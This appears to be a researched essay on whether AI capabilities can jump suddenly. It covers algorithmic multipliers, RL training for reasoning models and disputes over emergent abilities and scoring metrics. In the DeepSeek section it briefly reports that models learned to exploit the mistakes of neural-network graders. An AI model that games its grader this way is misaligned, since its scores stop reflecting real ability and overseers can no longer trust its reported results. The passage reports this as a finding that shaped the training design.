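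If extended to about 10^22 FLOP, these curves imply a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM. That much compute was typical for a notable model in 2023, though far below what the largest used. The move to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of about 2.6. The first two changes, whose benefits grow with compute, make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

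The total is far less certain than that share. The experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute in the budgets they describe, and extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the exponents. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM might also have scaled better with more tuning, because researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had tried letting the exponents change over time, but the fit was about as good as with fixed ones, so the historical data alone could not show whether the exponents had changed.

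If most of the gain does depend on scale, part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is an old idea producing larger gains as training runs grow. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares progress with growing and fixed compute, using larger totals from an earlier version of the study. With compute growing as it did historically, the efficiency of methods doubled about every seven months. For a model held at 10^18 FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, almost entirely because of the Transformer.

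The measured rate of progress then depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers of the same design. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, but their advantage over simpler Transformers, which have the same exponent, stays at a factor of two. Researchers who compare against LSTMs could therefore measure rapid progress in methods even in years when nobody invented a new one.

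Better data, rather than better training methods, may explain some of the gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, far less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

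Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well. They also measured only scores on fairly easy questions. But Epoch AI points out that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. Better data helps explain that improvement, which scale-dependence leaves unexplained.

### The Transformer

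An LSTM reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. A Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can use all the earlier words directly when it processes each word. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7, or to nearly two years of the usual improvement in methods. They cite an older comparison in which a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, though three years of other improvements may have contributed. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their experiments and estimated a factor of 77 at the compute budgets of 2017.

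If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, factors of 7.2 and 77 equal about 0.7 and 1.6 years of growth. So even the biggest known change of architecture would have put language models less than two years ahead of that trend when the new architecture first appeared.

The Transformer took time to reach the largest models. The earliest Transformer in the 2024 dataset that was built purely to predict text dates from 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-2 followed in 2019. Over the next few years, developers trained much larger models, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with them. Much of its benefit therefore came as faster progress over years of growing budgets. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues add that their estimate may be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

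### The Chinchilla correction

The second case changed how developers divided compute between model size and data, not the kind of network they trained. Because compute is roughly 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model only by using less data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into the model. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the budget would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so the same tenfold increase would make each roughly 3.2 times as large. The correction is named after their model, Chinchilla.

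Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the fact that Kaplan used small models and left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Assuming the DeepMind scaling law is true, Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from correcting the mistake. It gives a multiplier of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24, so small tests would hardly have revealed a problem that was serious at the largest scale.

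In practice the loss was smaller, because developers did not follow the 2020 recommendation to the letter. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and about 1.44 tokens of training text for each one, which works out at roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The DeepMind formula, with the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, gives

removable loss = 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28 = 0.042 + 0.192 = 0.234

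The second term is more than four times the first, so PaLM was short of data rather than parameters. With the best balance of the two, a developer could have reached the same loss with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, 3.6 times less than PaLM used. That is close to the factor of four that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated for models of PaLM's size, and it would be equivalent to about six months of progress.

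The mistaken advice stood for two years, but the correction spread quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues think that Google probably trained PaLM before the new scaling law was available and that OpenAI probably used it to train GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about a year after the DeepMind paper. Developers needed much more text to use the result, but they didn't need new chips or a new kind of network.

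### What can make a gain arrive suddenly

A compute overhang would make the jump larger, because the new method could use the spare compute at once. Companies already have some compute to redirect. Epoch AI reported in March 2026, after the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares, that final training runs account for only a minority of AI developers' spending on research and development compute. If a new method has a multiplier of ten and the company also makes its final run five times larger, effective compute rises fiftyfold. That puts the model 1.4 years ahead of trend, compared with 0.85 years from the new method alone.

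That leaves AI Impacts' question of why the company had not already done larger runs if they were worthwhile. One possible answer is that the old method could not use the extra compute. According to Patel and Han, many improvements to models were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible. Without them, training would have become unstable, run out of memory or become extremely slow. A method that removed such an obstacle could have a modest multiplier in a small test and still let the company use a lot of idle compute. But once the company had put that compute to use, it would again have to wait for new chips.

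A late discovery can produce a bigger jump than an early one. Forethought points out that a method that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain later, if its advantage grows with scale and nobody finds it before then. If the Transformer had been discovered in 2026 instead of 2017, the gain would have been several times larger. But a gain that large is also hard to miss. Forethought suggests that by 2026 even a badly built first version would have been perhaps a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM, so many researchers could have stumbled on it.

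A model can also combine several improvements. In theory, three threefold gains would multiply to a 27-fold gain and put a model 1.2 years ahead. The measurements by Gundlach's team, and by Patel and Han, suggest the real total would be lower, because improvements often fix the same weaknesses. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, combined a more efficient way for the network to draw on earlier words, changes to how the network divided work among specialised parts, and training to predict several tokens at once. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* treated the combination as an example of the usual yearly improvement of about threefold.

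Secrecy makes a jump harder for outsiders to see coming. If a company works in private for two years and then releases a model with two years' worth of ordinary gains, the model looks like a leap to the public even though it is on the old trend. The danger is that a company could find a method that puts it well ahead of the trend and keep the early tests private. Its competitors and the public would then learn about the method only from the finished model, with no time to prepare.

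### What spreads a gain out

Developers try new methods on small models first because a failed large run is expensive. If a method has a constant multiplier, one small trial can reveal it, and the company knows roughly what to expect from a large model. If the exponent has changed, trials at several sizes can show the old and new methods' curves separating. The company still has to extrapolate from these trials, which can go wrong, as it did when Kaplan's team drew the wrong conclusion from a careful series of small runs.

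Small trials can also overstate how well a method works. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in small models but not in large ones. A company that knew this would test a new method in gradually larger trials before risking its main model on it. These trials would give the company several chances to notice an unusual gain, though the whole series may take only months.

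Researchers usually keep tuning a method long after it first works. They must find good settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step, and the best settings often change with the size of the model. With the right settings, a simple optimiser called stochastic gradient descent trains Transformers nearly as well as a newer one, Adam, though researchers believed for years that it was much worse. When tuning takes years, the full gain from a new method arrives gradually. The Transformer, however, had most of its scaling advantage from the start, as later refinements to its components changed the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093.

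Rapid copying by competitors limits how long one company stays ahead, but it does not make the first jump smaller. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, within months and probably at a fraction of the development cost. Copying also makes later jumps less likely, because once every developer has the method, the next improvement starts from a higher common baseline and compute that used to be idle is already in use.

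### Newer methods with measured gains

Mixture-of-experts is one of the few recent methods with published multipliers at several scales. A mixture-of-experts model consists partly of many smaller networks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model can have many more parameters without needing more compute for each token. Gundlach and colleagues used a constant factor of two from earlier research. Forethought cites one study that found a factor of seven at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Both studies found that the gain increased with compute. On its own, a twentyfold multiplier would be worth about 1.1 years of progress. But developers including DeepSeek already use mixture-of-experts, so much of its benefit is part of the existing trend.

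By contrast, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study Forethought also cites, claims that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If so, the twelvefold gain from better data that Patel and Han measured would shrink in the largest models.

Other newer methods have supporters but less evidence of this kind. The AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that large developers had started to make bigger changes to their networks than in 2022 to 2024, and that a new optimiser, Muon, was gaining ground on AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. We can't infer from this wider use how much compute Muon saves, or whether the saving grows with scale.

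Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its release, would be harder to fit into this framework. Pre-training loss measures a model at the end of a training run, but continual learning is meant to improve the model after that. To calculate a compute multiplier, researchers would have to give an ordinary model and a continually learning one the same tasks over a period of use, count all the compute each consumed, and repeat the comparison at several scales.

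## Reinforcement learning for reasoning as a recent test case

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers. Until then developers had relied mainly on scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training. For o1, OpenAI changed the training method, adding a stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pre-training loss doesn't measure what this stage adds, so researchers have to judge it by what the models can do afterwards.

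### How the training works

In this kind of RL, a program grades each attempt as right or wrong. The model's attempts at a problem differ because it picks each word partly at random. Training on the graded attempts improves the model, which then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

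score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of everything written in the right attempts and lowers it for the wrong ones, in proportion to these scores. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so this kind of RL needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

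The model can write reasoning of any length up to some limit. If attempts with longer reasoning are right more often, training makes long reasoning more common, even if nobody tells the model to write more.

### What DeepSeek's experiment found

OpenAI released few details of o1's training, but DeepSeek published a much fuller account of a similar model in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. They gave it no human-written solutions to imitate, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it tried. They rewarded only correct final answers and the required format, and called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

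Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The team used simple rules to check answers to mathematics problems and test cases to check programs. They left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically. They also avoided using another neural network as the grader, since they had seen models learn to exploit such graders' mistakes.

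During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Both later scores are well above the average human competitor's.

The extra training took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, adding that much compute to pre-training would have cut the removable loss by about 0.2%.

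R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Its accuracy also jumped at step 8,200, but that was when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve might have mistaken the jump for a new ability.

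The gains depended heavily on the task. DeepSeek built its finished model, R1, in several stages, and tested it before and after a stage of RL on reasoning problems. Before that stage, the model had learned from a small set of worked solutions, so it started with higher scores than R1-Zero.

| Test | Type of task | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 59.0% | 74.0% |
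| CNMO 2024 | Chinese competition mathematics | 58.0% | 73.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 57.5% | 63.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 66.1% | 70.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 39.6% | 44.6% |
| ArenaHard | Varied requests from users | 77.0% | 73.2% |

Guo and colleagues say that R1 was not hugely better than the earlier DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, because checking each attempt took so long that they did little RL on such tasks. More compute or faster checking could remove that obstacle. Applying RL to writing is harder, because no simple rule can distinguish a good essay from a bad one.

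### Better training and longer answers

R1-Zero's rise on AIME combines two effects, because the model got better at reasoning and also spent more compute on each answer. OpenAI's charts for o1 help to separate them. One chart shows accuracy on AIME as RL compute increases, and the other as the finished model spends more compute on answering. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compared the slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). A hundredfold increase in answering compute took o1 from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in RL compute took it only from about 33% to 66%. In the middle of the range, the gains in percentage points are roughly

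gain from longer answers = 30 × log10(increase in answering compute)

gain from more RL = 15 × log10(increase in RL compute)

By this estimate, ten times as much RL is worth about as much as letting the model write three times as much.

A later OpenAI chart, based on another version of AIME, covers the training of o1 and its successor, o3. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew ten-thousandfold. The first thousandfold increase came from training o1, and the last tenfold increase came from training o3. If progress followed a straight line on the chart, o3's training contributed about 15 of the 62 percentage points.

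Comparing how much compute models use when answering to reach the same score is a cleaner test of training. o3 matched o1's score with about a third as many tokens. Ord found a similar saving from o3 to GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, so the improvement extended beyond mathematics. He takes this as a sign that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI has not published the figure.

Ord also compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.6 and 3.7. Only 3.7 was a reasoning model. When their answers were the same length, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from answers about 30 times as long, which would add around 44 points by the formula above. RL may have added only about 1% to the cost of training such models, but each answer costs 30 times as much when they reason at full length.

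RL still mattered because it enabled the model to make good use of a much longer answer, as Ord points out. An ordinary model told to write 30 times as much would probably repeat itself or lose track, so neither RL nor longer answers would have achieved much alone.

Further training can also make answers shorter. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company penalised its model for long reasoning. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by writing more, learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again by writing longer answers. Meta gives no exact token counts, but the pattern suggests that some of the extra text early reasoning models wrote was unnecessary.

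### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

A model that starts solving a problem after RL may have been able to solve it before, but only rarely. To find out, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. When each attempt has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

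1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

The team compared models of up to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

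RL can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves each 5% of the time. After RL, the model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average accuracy has risen from 5% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both and the new one would solve only one.

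Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the original model's successful answers to 25 hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The result also held in programming, where a lucky guess would hardly ever pass all the tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model use its best existing lines of reasoning more often, without teaching it new ones. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, let a model solve more problems however many attempts it had.

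DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is partly consistent with this. The base model's pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this data prepared the model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones.

The main reply is that Yue's team tested models that had not had enough RL. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours. They reported that the trained model found solution strategies the original lacked and rivalled larger models on some tests. Yue's team had left open whether much more RL would take a model past the limits of the original model.

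An experiment from October 2026 suggests that both sides' findings are real. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. In most cases, especially in mathematics, RL improved single-attempt accuracy but reduced the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, RL raised one model's single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

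Even that doesn't prove that RL taught the model anything new. If the model's chance of solving a problem rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 87%. A strategy that goes from extremely rare to uncommon will therefore look like a new ability in any test with a practical number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of reasoning, that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

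They also compared the strategies that one model used on 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the new answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, the original model always compared every pair of positions, whereas the RL-trained model used a faster search method in 11 of 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model never used a strategy, because one it used 2% of the time would be missing from all 16 about 72% of the time.

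If RL mostly brings out existing abilities, the starting model limits the size of the jump. Developers can estimate that limit before training by giving the model hundreds of attempts at problems with checkable answers. The jump could still be large in practice, because few users can pick out one right answer among 256. The jump could also be cheap enough for outsiders to cause by doing their own RL on a model whose parameters are public. That would be a version of the uncontrolled jump that Shah and colleagues described.

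If long RL training creates abilities, or makes extremely rare ones usable, the limit is harder to estimate. On BoxNet, a forecast based on 1,024 attempts by the original model would have missed at least 17% of the problems. R1-Zero improved quickly and with little compute, so its gains probably came mainly from abilities that were already within reach, but this is weaker evidence about what a far longer run could do.

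### Why the gain may be a one-off

When reasoning models first appeared, RL used so little compute that developers could increase it many times over without noticeably raising the cost of training. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. The table shows how total training compute changes when RL starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold at each step.

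| RL compute, relative to pre-training | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Ord estimates that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 15 points on a test like AIME, as long as the score stays in the middle of its range. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute adds only 9% to the cost of training, but raising it from the same amount as pre-training to ten times as much multiplies the cost by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had caught up with its pre-training compute. Ord thought in November 2025 that the other leading developers were close to that point. He expected that increasing RL compute another tenfold or hundredfold would bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which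 gains would no longer be cheap.

RL takes a lot of compute at large scale, partly because it gives the model so little to learn from. In pre-training, every word of text provides a correction, whereas in RL a model may write thousands of words and receive a single mark of right or wrong. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

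Khatri and colleagues examined the same problem experimentally, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL and C is the RL compute. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best method, the researchers estimated a B of about 2, which gives the following results.

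| RL compute, relative to C_mid | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain | 6% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |

A sixteenfold increase in compute, from a quarter of C_mid to four times C_mid, takes the model from almost none of the gain to almost all of it. When RL was still cheap, a company could have made that increase between one model and the next. The public would have seen a leap, but the company could have followed the curve during training. The next sixteenfold increase would add less than 6% of the gain.

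The team also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and its extrapolation closely matched the results up to 100,000. But OpenAI's curves on AIME were much shallower, since o1 and o3 together needed a ten-thousandfold increase to gain 62 points, so the steepness measured in one small model may be a poor guide to another model or test.

The ceiling can also change, because the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. In an early comparison, using more precise numbers in the final step of the network's calculations raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems. Longer answers also raised it, though they slowed progress at first. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL compute. Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings, so small trials can be misleading,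 as in pre-training.

These results weaken Ord's conclusion that RL is close to its effective limit. He calculated what happens when developers keep increasing RL compute with roughly the same methods. A better RL method would have its own compute multiplier, and a better pre-trained model would give RL a stronger starting point. Either could produce new gains, though developers could not repeat the first, nearly free increase in RL compute.

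Evidence from 2026 supports diminishing returns but does not show where the ceiling is. Meta reported in April that Muse Spark's accuracy on its training problems rose in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps, whether it had one attempt at each problem or 16. Accuracy on new tasks also rose smoothly. Meta presented this as predictable progress, which it is, but the straight line means that each further gain of the same size needs several times as much training. Sixteen attempts are also too few to settle the dispute about new abilities, because the original models in Yue's tests often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

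Cheng and colleagues tested the forecasts. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. The two formulas are almost identical in the middle of the curve, so doubling the compute is often not enough to distinguish them.

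### Was it a jump?

RL produced a clear jump in competition mathematics relative to training compute. R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 points with 3.75% more compute, a gain that no plausible extrapolation from pre-training would have predicted. In DeepSeek's tests, scores on programming contests and science questions with fixed answers also rose, but by less. DeepSeek's reasoning stage brought little or no improvement on general user requests.

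Ord's figures allow only a rough estimate of the effect on overall capability. Two earlier studies he cites, one based on board games, imply that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves capability about as much as a thousandfold increase in the compute used for answering. On his slopes, matching that gain would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, which is about the total increase he thought developers had made by November 2025. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a hundredfold gain is about 1.7 years of progress.

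That gain was spread over several models. The thousandfold increase on the chart for o1 would be worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, or about ten months of progress. Answers 30 times as long could add as much as another ten months, though the two gains overlap because answers also lengthen during training. So o1 may have been one to two years ahead of the trend on tasks that benefit from careful reasoning, followed by smaller gains with o3 and GPT-5.

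*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reaches a similar figure using measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete. It estimates that the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 added roughly two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and predicts a return to that pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute. RL may not explain all of the speedup, because Epoch AI's capability index also began to rise faster in early 2024, months before o1. One commenter on the post saw a rapid rise up to o3, then a return to the earlier slope from a higher level. A one-off increase in RL would produce that pattern, but the commenter looked only at tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and the slowdown was not clear at the 50% level.

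## Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

Capabilities could also jump through scale alone, without a new training method such as reinforcement learning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected evidence that this happens in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

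### Tasks that took off at some size

Most of the evidence came from few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved examples and then a new question, with no further training. One test covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved at about 10^23 FLOP, five times as much compute.

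In another test, Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even in their largest versions, which were trained with roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers had suspected that the network's design or training objective caused the failure. But Google's PaLM, which shared that basic design, did better than guessing once it was scaled to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the earlier failures had been poor evidence that a larger model would fail too.

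Some techniques also worked only in models trained with enough compute. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps helped with mathematics problems from about 10^23 FLOP. Training models to follow instructions hurt their performance on new tasks at 7 × 10^21 FLOP and improved it at 10^23 FLOP. A developer who tried either technique only on small models could reasonably have abandoned it.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts 137 abilities on Wei's list. But the graphs behind claims that abilities appear suddenly often have very few points. The two largest PaLM models differed by a factor of about eight in training compute, with no model in between. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of eight is 1.3 years of growth. An ability that improved steadily over that range would look sudden on the graph.

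The scale needed for some abilities has also fallen. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models with more parameters and more compute had not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and changes to the network may explain the difference. One team made instruction-following work at 68 billion parameters, and soon afterwards another did it with 11 billion. A developer could therefore cross a threshold by improving the training data, without training a larger model.

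### How a measure can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Many tests use exact match, which gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI notes that this gives the same score to a sum that is wrong by one digit and one that is wrong by a billion digits.

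If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, its accuracy on an answer of n tokens is

accuracy ≈ p^n

The table shows what this does to a ten-token answer.

| Chance that each token is right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
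| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.70 barely changes exact-match accuracy, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 takes accuracy from 11% to 60%. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises. A small test exaggerates the contrast, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on 100 questions about nine times out of ten and appear to lack the ability entirely.

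Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in another way, because the usual score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. Suppose it gives the right answer 20% and one wrong answer 40%. If training raises the right answer to 34% and lowers the wrong one to 33%, with the other two options sharing the rest, the score on that question goes from zero to one, but only after most of the improvement has happened.

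### What happened when researchers changed the measure

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they scored the answers by exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose suddenly with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer), performance improved smoothly with size.

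In another test, they kept exact-match scoring but wrote many more questions. Even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts, even though token errors are not really independent.

For models they could not run themselves, the researchers used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of the 39 measures used there showed any sign of emergence, and two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice score, accounted for over 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent by hand. This share would be less telling if most of the tasks used those two measures anyway, but a more direct check avoids that problem. When the researchers rescored the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump, using the Brier score (the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives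 and the correct answer), the jumps disappeared.

Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose. Networks that classify images normally improve smoothly as they grow. When the researchers gave credit only for classifying a whole set of images correctly, the same kind of network seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

BIG-Bench's 220 or so tasks, 40 measures and ten families of models also make about 88,000 combinations, and a few of those would probably show a jump by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities, but that the published examples are probably not good evidence of them.

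Wei's team had already measured the loss on the correct answer for six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores had not changed. They considered this an incomplete explanation because no one could use it to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

Schaeffer's experiments don't answer that objection. His team found smooth measures for abilities that larger models already had, so the results don't establish the conclusion in Stanford HAI's article that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight applies here, because a forecaster has to pick the measure beforehand and know how it relates to the thing people care about. The formula gives that relationship for arithmetic, but nobody has an equally simple one for an ability such as finding a security flaw in an unfamiliar program.

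### When only complete success counts

A nearly correct answer is often useless in practice. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number may go to the wrong person. In such cases, exact-match scoring measures what the user wants, and the jump in the user's results is real even if the model's error rate fell smoothly.

Long tasks make this much stronger. If a model completes each step with probability p and any mistake ruins the whole task, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

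length = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 95% |

A test of single steps would hardly distinguish a model that gets 99% of steps right from one that gets 99.9% right. But on a 500-step task, the first model would almost always fail, while the second would succeed more often than not.

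Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on how fast the error rate falls. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 means making a tenth as many mistakes, which would take 3.3 years if mistakes halved every year. The length of task the model could complete would double steadily each year, and the 500-step task would gradually become feasible. That length would jump only if the error rate fell unusually far from one model to the next.

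### An experiment on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. To complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps half the time, a model needs success rates per step of 0.50, 0.71, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.96. Each doubling of task length therefore requires a smaller gain in accuracy per step.

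They then tested how long models can keep going on a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it got one word and had to add that word's number to a running total, then give the new total without writing out any reasoning. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion.

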